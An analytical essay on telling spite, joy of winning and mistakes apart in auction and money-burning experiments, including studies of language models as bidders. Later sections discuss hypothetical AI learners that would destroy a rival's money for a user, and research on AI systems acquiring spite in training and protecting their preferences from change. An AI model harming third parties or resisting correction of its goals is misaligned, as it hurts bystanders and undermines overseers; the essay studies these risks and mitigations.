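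In *Entry into Auctions*, Ertaç, Hortaçsu and Roberts asked 69 students how much they would pay to enter first-price or second-price auctions against computers. They used the BDM procedure, so it was in the students' interest to answer honestly. The offers were too high for a selfish, risk-neutral bidder 97% of the time in first-price auctions and 90% of the time in second-price ones. Fear of losing would have lowered the offers, though Ertaç and colleagues don't make this comparison. Spite can't explain the high offers either, unless the students felt spite towards the computers.

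Ertaç and colleagues then checked whether the joy of winning that would explain the second-price bids would also explain students' offers to enter first-price auctions. If joy explains every second-price overbid, the joy of winning, w, averaged about 4.2 for objects worth between 25 and 100. They combined this with an estimate of risk aversion from the first-price bids. The table shows the offers the models predicted and the students' actual offers, as percentages of the object's value.

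| | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion only | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Joy of winning only | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Both | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Actual offers | 27% | 26% | 27% |

(These figures treat joy as a fixed amount. A version in which it grows with the object's value gives slightly better predictions, which average 65% of the actual offers according to Ertaç and colleagues.)

A model with both motives fit the behaviour best overall, but it fit men well and women poorly. The remaining gap did not grow with the object's value, and Ertaç and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy taking part as well as winning.

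The weak point is the measure of joy of winning, which includes every second-price overbid. A student who overbid by mistake would therefore appear to enjoy winning. The same student might also overestimate her chances and pay too much to enter, which would make the model look successful. The first-price and second-price bidders were also different people.

Students may not have thought of the computers as the experimenters intended, either. If they expected the computers to bid as the other students did, the share of offers that were too high falls to 69% in the second-price auction but is still 92% in the first-price auction.

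### Changing the price of a mistake

Georganas and colleagues left the human rivals and the prize in place and changed how much a mistake cost. In 60 rounds of second-price auctions, they multiplied any loss by 0.1, 1 or 20 and told subjects whenever the multiplier changed. This makes no difference to a selfish bidder who understands the auction, because she bids her value and never makes a loss. These were the average overbids in four groups of sessions, for values between 0 and 100:

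| Bidders per auction | Order of multipliers | Losses × 0.1 | Losses × 1 | Losses × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 20, 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 20, 1, 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

In the first two groups, overbidding fell as soon as the multiplier rose to 20, before subjects could have learned from the larger losses. Earlier losses had been rare and small. Subjects had apparently not discovered that bidding their value is always best, but they responded sensibly when overbidding could lose them more money.

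The model of optimistic irrationality predicts this pattern. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 bids 52. In the extra auctions she wins by doing so, she pays about 51 on average. If she underestimates that price by 5%, she expects to pay 48.5 and thinks the extra wins are profitable. Georganas and colleagues prove that, in their model, bidders who overestimate their chance of winning overbid only if they also underestimate what they will pay, since a better chance of making a loss is not attractive. If three bidders each underestimate the price by 5% and slightly exaggerate how close the other bidders' values are, the model predicts bids about 10%, 5% and 0.5% above value for the three multipliers.

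But joy of winning and spite also predict less overbidding when losses count for more. Someone who gets w from winning will accept a loss only until the multiplied loss equals w, so she overbids by w divided by the multiplier. The size of the response is harder to explain this way. If everyone in the first group had the same w, fitting the overbids would require a w of about 0.8 when losses counted for a tenth, 2.8 when they counted in full and 21 when they counted twentyfold.

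Even so, when Georganas and colleagues compared statistical models, a version of joy of winning fitted the data slightly better overall than their own model. They object that it doesn't explain why joy should matter in a sealed-bid auction and not in an ascending one. The objection is reasonable, but joy of winning also fitted slightly better in the ascending-auction data they examined.

The bids showed little sign of spite. Only 12 of the 867 bids between 95 and 100 came from people with values in the bottom quarter of the range. However, losing bidders never learned the price, so a spiteful bidder couldn't see whether she had hurt anyone, which may have made spite less satisfying.

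Practice did not remove the overbidding. In the sessions that began with multipliers of 1 and 0.1, bids did not move towards value over the first 40 rounds. Across the experiment, bidders lost money in only about 6% of auctions with these lower multipliers, and the median loss was 10 cents, so they had little to learn from.

### Kindness towards computers

Researchers who study cooperation have used computer partners to tell kindness, rather than spite, apart from confusion. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Suppose there are four players and each unit in the pot pays every player 0.4. Contributing a unit then costs the giver a net 0.6 and earns the other three 1.2 between them. A selfish player who understands this gives nothing, so a contribution may reflect either kindness, which is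 a negative α in the terms used for the bidder, or confusion about the game.

In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had some people play with computers that received no money. These players had no reason to contribute out of kindness, so Houser and Kurzban treated their contributions as confusion. By that measure, confusion accounted for about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game between people.

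Earlier experiments had divided people into "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, and selfish players, who give little. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found the same types when people played with computers instead of other people. Those who misunderstood how to make money contributed more, and passing the standard comprehension questions did not guarantee that someone understood the game.

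Confusion can therefore make the same person look kind in one game and spiteful in another. If she doesn't realise that contributing and overbidding cost her money, she will seem generous when she contributes and spiteful towards her rival when she overbids.

Someone who attributes contributions to kindness could answer that people may be kind to computers out of habit, because they follow rules that work well with humans and don't stop to ask who benefits. If so, contributions to a computer group are partly social, and subtracting them removes some real kindness along with the confusion. Similarly, a bidder who overbids against a computer can't harm anyone, but she may be following a rule she learned from competing with people. We can't tell from the experiment whether to call that rule a preference or a mistake.

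## Which choices and which assumptions would separate all three?

Removing one motive from an auction usually changes another. An experimenter could instead give one person several tasks in which spite and joy of winning matter to different degrees, and work out both from how her choices differ. Three tasks are enough if she values money in proportion to its amount, is equally spiteful and careful in every task, and makes no systematic error that favours winning.

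If the experimenter varies the stakes, he no longer needs to assume that she is equally careful. But varying the stakes cannot show whether a constant pull towards winning is a pleasure or a mistake. To determine that, he needs other evidence and a decision about what counts as a mistake.

### Three tasks for three unknowns

The following design is not from the literature. It assumes that a woman with an anonymous rival chooses by the logit rule. The log-odds of an option (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) then equal λ times what she gains by choosing it over the alternative. She chooses the option 50% of the time when its log-odds are 0, 73% when they are 1, and 88% when they are 2.

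- **Private choice.** She picks one of two payments, and the better one is worth x more. The rival gets nothing either way. The log-odds of the better payment are λx.
- **Destruction.** She can pay c to destroy D of the rival's money. The log-odds of paying are λ(αD − c).
- **Contest.** She can pay k to win a prize of V, which otherwise goes to the rival. Winning brings her the prize, the pleasure w, and the satisfaction αV of keeping it from him, so the log-odds are λ((1 + α)V + w − k).

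The experimenter solves the tasks in order:

| Task | Stakes | How often she chooses it | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private choice | x = 1 | 73% | λ = 1 | λ = 1 |
| Destruction | c = 1, D = 4 | 73% | 4α − 1 = 1 | α = 0.5 |
| Contest | V = 4, k = 5 | 88% | 6 + w − 5 = 2 | w = 1 |

A selfish woman with the same precision would pay only 27% of the time in the second and third tasks, because each payment leaves her 1 unit poorer.

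The experimenter would need a lot of choices from her. If she made 100 independent choices in each task, the standard error would be about 0.08 for α, her spite, and 0.44 for w, her joy of winning. He could then be fairly sure that she was spiteful, but w might be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.9.

### If she is more careful in the contest

The private choice has to be slightly difficult, such as comparing two sums, or she would always choose the better payment. Her precision in that choice may therefore differ from her precision in a contest, which may excite her or hold her attention.

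Suppose her precision in the contest is 2. Log-odds of 2 then mean that she gains 1 unit by paying, and the prize and her spite already account for that unit, so w is 0. If her precision is 0.5, the same choices imply that w is 3. The experimenter can find out which is right by changing the price. The table shows how often each of these women would pay:

| Price k | λ = 1, w = 1 | λ = 2, w = 0 | λ = 0.5, w = 3 |
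|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 98% | 92% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 73% | 50% | 82% |
| 7 | 50% | 12% | 73% |

Each extra unit of price lowers the log-odds by λ, so two prices are enough to measure her precision in the contest. Two values of c are enough to measure it in the destruction task. The private choice is then useful only as a check.

This works only if her utility is linear in money. Suppose paying the sixth unit reduces her utility twice as much as paying each of the first five. If her log-odds fall from 2 to 1 when the price rises from 5 to 6, her precision is 0.5 and w is 3. An experimenter who assumed linear utility would conclude that both were 1. Testing a third price would reveal the mistake, because at a price of 4 her log-odds would be 2.5 instead of the 3 he would predict.

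The contest calculation also uses the α from the destruction task. If competition makes her more spiteful, so that her α rises to 0.75 in the contest, w is 0 again. Changing the prize helps a little. Each extra unit of V raises the log-odds by λ(1 + α), which is 1.75 for this woman when λ = 1 and would be 1.5 if her α had stayed at 0.5. But it would also be 1.75 if her α had stayed at 0.5 and her joy of winning increased by a quarter of any increase in the prize. To separate these cases, the experimenter would have to make the prize worth different amounts to her and to the rival, because spite depends on what he loses and this kind of joy depends on what she wins.

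The destruction task needs varied stakes for another reason. People in a laboratory may press a button because there is little else to do. If a woman has no spite but boredom makes pressing the button worth 2 units to her, she will pay 1 to destroy 4 exactly as often as someone with α = 0.5. The experimenter would then report an α of 0.5 and a w of 1, when the true values were 0 and 3. If he raised D from 4 to 8, the person with α = 0.5 would pay 95% of the time, while the bored woman would still pay 73%.

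### Do people destroy money as the formula predicts?

Economists have run many versions of the destruction task, which they call money burning. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people, mostly students, play in groups of four. The players first won money by betting, and the two whose names came first in the alphabet received extra money. Everyone could then pay between 0.02 and 0.25 per unit to burn the others' money. The design above uses the highest of these prices. Although burning could not earn them anything, 62.5% of the players burned some money, and the average player lost 48.7% of her earnings.

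Confusion doesn't seem to explain the burning. Among players who appeared to understand the game, an additional spoken explanation reduced the share who burned from 67% to 58%, but the average loss rose from 46% to 58% of earnings.

Under the formula, a higher price should make people less likely to burn, but Zizzo and Oswald found no relationship between the price and the decision to burn. The price affected only the amount burned, which fell from an average of about 940 units at prices up to 0.1 to 525 at a price of 0.25. An experimenter who estimated precision from the effect of price on the decision to burn would get a figure near zero and could not determine α.

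A constant α also gives every unit of a rival's money the same weight. Players who had received no extra money burned the others' gifts much more heavily than their betting winnings, so they seem to have cared whether the money was deserved. Players who had received extra money may have expected others to burn theirs and retaliated in advance. Zizzo's later experiment, *Fear the Evil Eye*, put only one randomly chosen player's decisions into effect. Almost half of the players still burned money, but a player could still resent what she thought the others had decided.

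Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, separated retaliation from spite. They gave 300 students three tasks in which burning half of a partner's 60 Czech crowns was free:

- Both partners decided at the same time.
- Each student said whether she would burn if her partner had burned, and whether she would if he hadn't.
- Each student had 30 crowns and could burn the money of a partner who had 60 and could do nothing to her.

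A spiteful student should burn her partner's money every time. One who retaliates should burn it only if her partner has burned hers, and one who dislikes inequality should also burn the money of the richer, inactive partner. Only 1.7% of the students (five people) fitted the spiteful pattern. Another 45% retaliated, 6% disliked inequality and 45% never burned. When both partners decided at the same time, 8.6% burned, and most of these students were retaliators, even though no one had yet harmed them.

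This result casts doubt on money burning as a measure of α whenever both players can burn. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2008), players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they could hide it behind random losses, which the paper attributes to pleasure in destruction. Some of those players may have expected their partners to do the same. Staněk and colleagues recommend tasks in which only one of the two players can burn.

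*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used such a task and also let people be generous. Each of 346 participants could spend points to raise or lower another person's score by three times as much. Only 8.4% lowered it, while 66% raised it and 25% left it alone. If these choices contained no errors, those who lowered the score had an α above 1/3 and those who raised it had an α below −1/3. Watson and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments exaggerated spite by letting people choose only between harming someone and doing nothing. Their own experiment may have exaggerated kindness, because they called the other person a "partner" and began with a game that resembled an exercise in trust.

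People were much more spiteful in an auction. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, had 48 students bid in 16 second-price auctions, in groups of three. After a first round of bids, everyone saw the highest one and then submitted a final bid. Losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so many bidders had no reason to win. They could still raise their bids to just below the highest first bid, which cost them nothing and made the winner pay more.

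Nearly 70% of these bidders' final bids did either no harm or the greatest harm possible. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity, five did the greatest harm every time and six never did any. Because doing harm cost bidders nothing, the experiment measured how common spite was but not how strong it was. The amount of harm bidders could do varied widely but made no difference to how spitefully they bid. If they had been making logit errors, it should have made a difference, because a spiteful bidder gains more from doing a lot of harm than from doing a little.

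The contrast between these tasks suggests that the weakest part of the three-task design is its assumption that α is stable across tasks. Measuring destruction within the contest, by varying what the rival loses, would be better than reusing a figure from a less competitive setting.

### A mistake that looks exactly like joy of winning

Suppose a woman gets no pleasure from winning but wrongly believes that the experimenter will refund 1 unit of the price if she wins. She treats a price of 5 as 4 and a price of 6 as 5. In general, if a systematic error makes winning seem worth m more than it is, her log-odds in the contest are

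**λ((1 + α)V + w + m − k)**

The experimenter can vary the prize, the price and the rival's loss, but w and m will always appear as a sum. In the example, he can learn only that w + m = 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some ambiguity of this kind remains in any set of choices, and here it is a single unknown number.

Varying the stakes exposes mistakes that grow with the stakes. If a selfish woman overestimates every prize by half, each extra unit of prize will affect her choices as much as if she had α = 0.5. She won't pay to destroy the rival's money, so the destruction task rules out spite, but her mistake will still look like a joy of winning that grows with the prize.

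### Letting her bet on what she believes

The belief in a refund is false, and an experimenter can test whether the woman holds it by offering her bets. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a procedure that would work here. The experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the woman chooses between two bets. One pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the rules include a refund. The other pays $1 with probability r if they don't. If she thinks the probability of a refund is p, the first bet wins with probability p(1 − r) and the second with probability (1 − p)r. The first is better when r is below p, so the value of r at which she switches equals p.

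If she switches at 1, she is certain of the refund, so m is 1 and w is 0. If she switches at 0.5, she expects half a unit back, so w is 0.5. If she always bets against the refund, expecting a refund isn't why she is drawn to winning.

Köszegi and Rabin's general method is to assume just enough about a person's preferences for her bets to reveal her beliefs, compare those beliefs with the true probabilities, and then look for a theory of her preferences and mistakes that also explains her behaviour elsewhere. Their main example is someone who bets as if tails had a 55% chance after six heads in a row and a 45% chance after six tails. She could have a taste for betting on changes in coin flips, but they call such a taste "wacky" and conclude that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a side is due if it hasn't come up for a while.

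Identifying her mistake also helps to show what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she prefers to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she prefers the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she thinks she is giving blueberries the better chance each time, so she must like them more. Similarly, an experimenter who knows about the imaginary refund can subtract it and find w.

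But the second step of the method relies on the alternative explanation being absurd. Almost nobody has a taste for betting on changes in coin flips, whereas many people enjoy winning. Köszegi and Rabin discuss a closer parallel, in which small investors trade so often that fees consume much of their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate the shares they buy. Köszegi and Rabin propose offering them bets on those shares, and would treat bets in favour as strong evidence of a mistake. That seems right, but an investor can overestimate her shares and enjoy trading too, and the bets wouldn't show how much of her trading the mistake explained.

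Köszegi and Rabin raise two further problems with their method. It assumes that money is worth the same to a person whether or not the event she bets on happens. An investor who will be poorer if the market falls may bet on a fall because she would need the money then. Similarly, a bidder might bet that she will lose her own auction, so that she has some consolation if she does. The experimenter could avoid this by asking her to bet on other people's auctions, but she may be more realistic about their chances than about her own.

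The other problem is that a mistake may have several sources. In their example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and then asks for it during labour. The later choice was right for her if she had underestimated the pain, but the earlier one was right if she lost her self-control. A bidder might likewise bet that she will bid her value of 50 and then bid 67. She may have underestimated how much she would enjoy winning, or she may have been carried away, so an observer who knows only that she mispredicted her bid can't tell whether w is 17 or 0.

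Beliefs about the rival are useful for separating spite from retaliation. Staněk and colleagues paid students to predict whether their partner would burn. Among those who burned in response to burning, each extra percentage point in the prediction went with an increase of about half a percentage point in the chance of burning. This fits retaliation, although people who plan to burn may also assume that others are like them. (The payment rule as printed in the paper would reward predictions of 0 or 100% over honest ones in between. This is presumably a misprint.)

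### Practice, explanation and her own account

Some mistakes don't involve a belief that a bet could test. A woman may pay to win because "win" sounds like the right answer. To detect this, the experimenter could give her practice, explain the task, ask for her reasons or time her choices.

Practice should remove mistakes without changing preferences. People would probably stop believing in the imaginary refund after the first few payments. Practice works less well in second-price auctions, where overbidding rarely costs the bidder money. It can also change preferences, since the thrill of winning may wear off. If a woman's log-odds in the contest fall from 2 to 1 over an afternoon, she may have corrected a mistake or come to enjoy winning less.

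In Kimbrough and Reiss's auctions, bidders instead did more harm with practice. The share of the possible harm they inflicted rose by an average of about two percentage points per auction. Most individuals were consistent, but of the 12 who changed, 10 became more spiteful. They may have needed time to notice that they could harm others for free, in which case their later bids are a better guide to their α. Kimbrough told Live Science, in *The Science of Spite Explained*, that the reason for the increase was unclear and could have been impatience.

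A more direct way to identify mistakes is to show people where their choices are inconsistent and see whether they revise them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to say which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rule.

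An experimenter could do the same with the rule "never bid more than the object is worth to you". If a bidder endorses the rule, bids 67 for an object worth 50, and lowers her bid when she sees the conflict, the overbid was probably a mistake. If she keeps the bid and drops the rule, the overbid probably wasn't a mistake. Of all the evidence here, her response comes closest to separating w from m, because it works whether or not the mistake is a false belief. It also fits the common idea of a mistake as something a person would correct if she understood it.

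But this depends on the normative assumption that her choice after the explanation has more authority than her choice before it. She may lower her bid to please the experimenter, or because an explanation in terms of money made the pleasure of winning seem childish. A fair explanation would have to cover what a higher bid can cost her, what it can cost her rival, and how it raises her chance of winning. And if she feels the pleasure of winning only during an auction, she may underrate it when she calmly revises her bid afterwards.

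People's own accounts are less reliable, at least about spite. Watson and colleagues asked participants what they had done to the other person's score. Of the 29 who had lowered it, 13 didn't answer, and only 9 of the other 16 said they had lowered it. If the remaining 7 were confused, and those who didn't answer were confused equally often, fewer than 5% of all participants were deliberately spiteful. But those who didn't admit lowering the score may have been ashamed, in which case their choices are better evidence than their answers. In Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment, some spiteful bidders said they wanted to teach others not to bid so high. Kimbrough pointed out that this made no sense, because everyone had already submitted their first bids for all 16 auctions. Those bidders may have misunderstood the experiment, or wanted to punish people and looked for a reason afterwards.

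Response times are the weakest of these sources. Nielsen and Rehbeck found in a shorter online experiment that mistakes were correlated with response times. But people also take longer to choose between options they like almost equally, so a slow choice need not be a mistake. And a woman who is certain of her refund may decide quickly. Response times may therefore help to measure precision, but they are little help in detecting a systematic error.

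### Which choices should count?

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is good for a person without first separating her motives from her mistakes. Their criterion ranks option x above y only if x is unambiguously chosen over y, which means, roughly, that she never chooses y when x is available, so the criterion never overrules her choices.

Suppose a bidder who values an object at 50 buys it for 60 in a sealed-bid auction, but always drops out of an ascending auction when the price reaches 50. The auction format is what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, a circumstance that may influence a choice without being part of what the person is choosing between. As they note in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, standard economics assumes that such conditions make no difference. Here the format changes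 her choice, so their criterion can't determine whether she is better off with the object or with her 60.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, in which the analyst discards choices he has good reason to distrust. If he discards the sealed bid because the bidder misunderstood the rules, he concludes that she is better off keeping her money. If he discards the ascending auction because the rising price frightened her, he concludes that she is better off with the object. He has to assume that he can recognise a suspect choice without already knowing what she wants, and that the choices he keeps are sound. Both assumptions are reasonable when she can't say correctly who pays what. They are much harder to defend when she knows the rules but is excited, because she may be paying for the excitement.

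Noise is another difficulty, because under the logit rule a person chooses each option some of the time and so never unambiguously chooses anything. The woman in the three-task design takes the smaller private payment 27% of the time, so under a strict reading of the criterion, the analyst could not even say that she is better off with the larger one. To say so, he would have to discard those choices as slips, which requires a view about what she was trying to do.

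Bernheim nevertheless argues that methods that infer well-being from behaviour, such as Köszegi and Rabin's, face "serious conceptual difficulties". According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a criterion based directly on choice avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about what people are trying to achieve. That is an advantage for someone who has to compare policies, but it is less useful to an observer who wants to know whether a bidder is spiteful, because the criterion gives no estimate of α or w.

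Köszegi and Rabin argue that every approach, including the standard one, depends on assumptions that choices can't test. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without giving her a choice. Her choices could never refute this, because a choice always gives her an alternative. Economists ignore the possibility because it is absurd.

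A milder version is plausible. A bidder might be glad to see her rival lose money but refuse to cause the loss herself. She would not destroy his money at any price and would never bid to hurt him, so every task described here would give her an α of 0. The bidder's formula excludes her by assumption, since it counts only what each of them ends up with and who wins.

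## What goes wrong if the learner picks the wrong explanation?

A learner that misunderstands why a woman overbids can do harm when it acts for her outside the kind of auction where it observed her.

### Three learners and one bidder

Suppose her values range from 0 to 100 and she always bids (2v + 100)/3, so she bids 67 for an object worth 50. Her rivals bid the same way. Three learners have seen her values and thousands of her second-price bids, and each has an explanation that fits them exactly:

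- The spite learner thinks she has α = 1.
- The joy learner thinks winning is worth a third of the gap between her value and 100, which comes to 17 when her value is 50.
- The error learner thinks she wants only money but overestimates what things are worth to her.

Each learner now has to help her in new situations, in which she always values the item at 50. It may bid for her against a machine that repeats her old rivals' bids but earns nothing for anyone. It may be able to spend 1 unit of her money to destroy 4 units of a human rival's. Or it may advise her before she bids against a person.

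| | Bid against the machine | Destroy the rival's money? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite learner | 50 | Yes | Bid 67 |
| Joy learner | 67 | No | Bid 67 |
| Error learner | 50 | No | Bid 50 |

In each situation, a different learner disagrees with the other two. The next table shows how much she gains or loses on average, by her own standards, when that learner decides.

| If she is in fact | Bidding 67 against the machine, not 50 | Paying 1 to destroy 4 | Taking the advice to bid 50, not 67 |
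|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | −2.1 | +3 | −3.1 |
| Eager to win | +2.1 | −1 | −2.1 |
| Mistaken | −2.1 | −1 | +2.1 |

(The example is not from the literature, but it uses the bid functions derived earlier.)

If she wants only money, the joy learner's bids against the machine cost her the entire profit she would have made by bidding 50, for wins she doesn't value. The learner could make this mistake even if it were right about how she feels towards people, since participants in van den Bos and colleagues' study overbid against humans but not against computers.

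The error learner's advice is the easiest to correct, because the bidder can refuse it and her refusal is evidence about what she wants. But if she trusts the learner, she may bid 50 whatever her motive. A learner that interpreted her compliance as agreement would then become more confident in a mistaken diagnosis.

The spite learner does the most damage to someone else, the rival. It gives every unit of the rival's money the same weight, so it will keep paying until the rival has nothing left or she runs out of money.

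A learner that spreads its belief over all three explanations can still make this mistake. Suppose it thinks she is spiteful with probability p. Destroying the money then has an expected value to her of 3p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/4. So a learner that finds the three explanations equally likely will destroy the money, although it thinks she is probably not spiteful. The learner counts the rival's loss only as something she might enjoy. Seeing more bids of the same kind would not change p.

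### How an AI system could acquire spite from people

The spite learner has a belief about somebody else's motives, whereas Macé and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that themselves come to value harming others. They describe several ways training could produce this. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, lowering the other agents' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. A reputation for spite may also help, because others give way to an agent they expect to fight however much it loses. Or a system may become spiteful by generalising badly from training that seemed harmless.

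The remaining route is inference from people, which can be right or wrong. Suppose developers train a system to imitate a woman who often retaliates when she gains nothing by it. Training might favour a system that values retaliation for its own sake, because such a system would reproduce her behaviour well.

Their example of a wrong inference comes from negotiation. People often make the "fixed-pie error": they overestimate how far one side's gain is the other side's loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer could accept delivery in March instead of May, which would earn her 1 and save the seller 6. Because he seems so keen on March, she assumes it must be bad for her and refuses. A learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate would infer that she knowingly gave up 1 to deny him 6, and so that α is at least 1/6, even though she bears him no ill will. A system trained to pursue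 the inferred reward would turn down deals that help the other side, even where the buyer herself would have seen that both could gain.

Macé and colleagues worry about this mainly because spite reduces what the spiteful side loses in a conflict. A fight that destroys 10 units on each side leaves an agent with α = 1 no worse off, since it counts the other's loss as a gain. They also expect agents to protect their own preferences from change, so spite acquired in training might outlast other habits.

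They propose that developers filter the human and AI-generated data that systems learn to imitate, and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave towards others. Developers could also reward absolute instead of relative performance, or search for inputs that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses. In auctions, developers can delete every bid above the bidder's value without knowing why people made it, but this removes bids made for the joy of winning along with spiteful ones. Negotiations are harder to filter, since a refusal may be spiteful, confused or sensible.

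Macé and colleagues also call for tests of spite, but acknowledge that someone must first work out what would count as strong evidence. We may sometimes want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it, so a test has to distinguish deterrence from a taste for harm. They suggest automating the comparison of these two hypotheses and examining the reasoning behind a punishment. Good behaviour in training is not enough, because if the threat of a harsh punishment keeps everyone cooperative, no agent ever carries it out and training never corrects its harshness.

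Removing spite could backfire, because rivals may offer worse deals to a system they no longer fear. Macé and colleagues accept this but expect the effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the system is or may already have committed themselves. They are less sure whether developers who failed to give a system the goals they intended could still control one part of its goals, and this is the situation where their proposals matter most.

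A critic could add that human behaviour contains little spite for a system to learn. Only 1.7% of the students tested by Staněk and colleagues fitted the spiteful pattern. Macé and colleagues agree that a general wish to harm others is rare, but they describe the wish to punish wrongdoing as ubiquitous. They quote a 2019 review of research on revenge, which reports that people base punishment more on the offence than on deterrence, and take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. If that is right, a system that inferred people's motives accurately would be more likely to acquire vengefulness than general malice.

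All of this evidence is about people, or about theoretical models of how preferences evolve. Macé and colleagues report no experiment in which an AI system became spiteful by inferring spite from human choices, and they say they aren't confident that their interventions would work.

### Should a system serve a spiteful preference?

Even if the spite learner is right about the woman, it cannot learn from any amount of data about her whether it should destroy the rival's money for her.

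In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends on her own preferences, but he made two corrections before adding different people's preferences together. He first replaced the preferences a person shows with those she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned carefully. This would remove overbidding by someone who overestimates what an item is worth to her. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survived the first correction.

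Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help her hurt another. The spiteful woman still deserves consideration, but her hostility should not count in deciding what is good for society. Harsanyi was writing about society's choices, but his argument applies at least as well to an assistant. An assistant that followed it would bid 50 for her and would not try to make her rival pay more.

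Jeremy Bentham took the opposite view in 1789. He thought that even the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer is good in itself, and bad only because of what it leads to. A follower of Bentham can reply to Harsanyi that we need not exclude spite, because the victim's loss will normally outweigh the spiteful person's pleasure.

The bidder's formula shows when this reply works, if we assume a unit of money matters equally to everyone. Paying 1 to destroy 4 is worth 4α − 1 to her and costs the rival 4, so total utility falls unless α is above 1.25. The auction experiments implied much lower values, about 0.07 and 0.66. For one ordinary spiteful person, we therefore reach the same verdict whether we count the spite or exclude it.

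The verdicts differ when many people resent the same victim. Five people with α = 0.5 would together gain 10 from his loss of 4, so a simple sum would favour destroying his money, but Harsanyi's rule forbids it. A follower of Bentham would have to accept the result or point to further harms, such as everyone's fear of becoming the next victim. Harsanyi's answer seems better here, although his rule is less simple than letting each person's preferences decide what is good for her.

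Harsanyi's rule also requires someone to decide which preferences are antisocial. In the money-burning game of *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend their own money to cut the bonus of someone who had used a language model to do a task. The researchers designed the game so that the main reason to do this would be that the other person hadn't earned the bonus. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, but wanting to shrink an undeserved bonus may also reflect a concern for fairness.

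Even with this rule, the assistant has to work out her motives. It can refuse to destroy money whichever explanation is right, because only the rival's loss could make that worthwhile. But it should bid 67 for her if she enjoys winning and 50 if she is spiteful.

### Language models as the bidders

Researchers have also begun to study language models as bidders. If a model overbids, there is one more possible explanation than for a person, because a model trained on human writing might simply be imitating human bidders.

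Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions with three bidders, all played by the same model. They told every bidder to maximise its expected profit, and compared the bids with figures they reconstructed from published experiments on people. The results below are for second-price auctions with independent private values. They give the average size of the deviation from value as a percentage of the average value, and the counts of bids above and below value exclude bids within 2% of it.

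| Bidder | Average deviation | Direction of the deviating bids |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | About 92% above value |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% below |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | About two-thirds above |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | All below |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 94% below |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Only one deviating bid |

Most of the models that deviated did so by bidding too little, which neither spite, joy of winning nor imitation of human bidders predicts. A learner that assumed the models made no mistakes would have to conclude that they disliked winning or were kind. For example, a kind bidder with α = −0.1 and a value of 50 out of 100 would bid 44 if she expected her rival to bid his value.

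Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid in one setting, as people do, but when the bidders' values were related to one another, 70% of its deviating bids were too low. A constant joy of winning would have raised its bids in both settings.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, provide better evidence that the underbids are mistakes. They compared sealed bids with an ascending price in auctions with values from 0 to 49. The models did not learn when their rivals dropped out, so staying in until the price reached 30 had exactly the same consequences as a sealed bid of 30. A model with stable motives and no errors should therefore have behaved the same way in both formats. The average deviations from value were quite different:

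| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A prompt that laid out the possible payoffs also roughly halved the deviations. The short plans the models wrote before bidding did not show a corresponding gain in understanding, which is a reason to distrust a model's explanation of its bids.

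These experiments separate error from the other explanations fairly well, but they give little evidence of whether a model would be spiteful without a set goal, because Shah and colleagues instructed it to maximise profit. Models may also bid better because they remember a known strategy. In the ascending auction, GPT-5-mini wrote out the dominant strategy instead of making the separate decisions, so no bids could be recorded. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that recent models often recognise well-known economic games, and warn that a model that does so may act more like an economics student than a participant.

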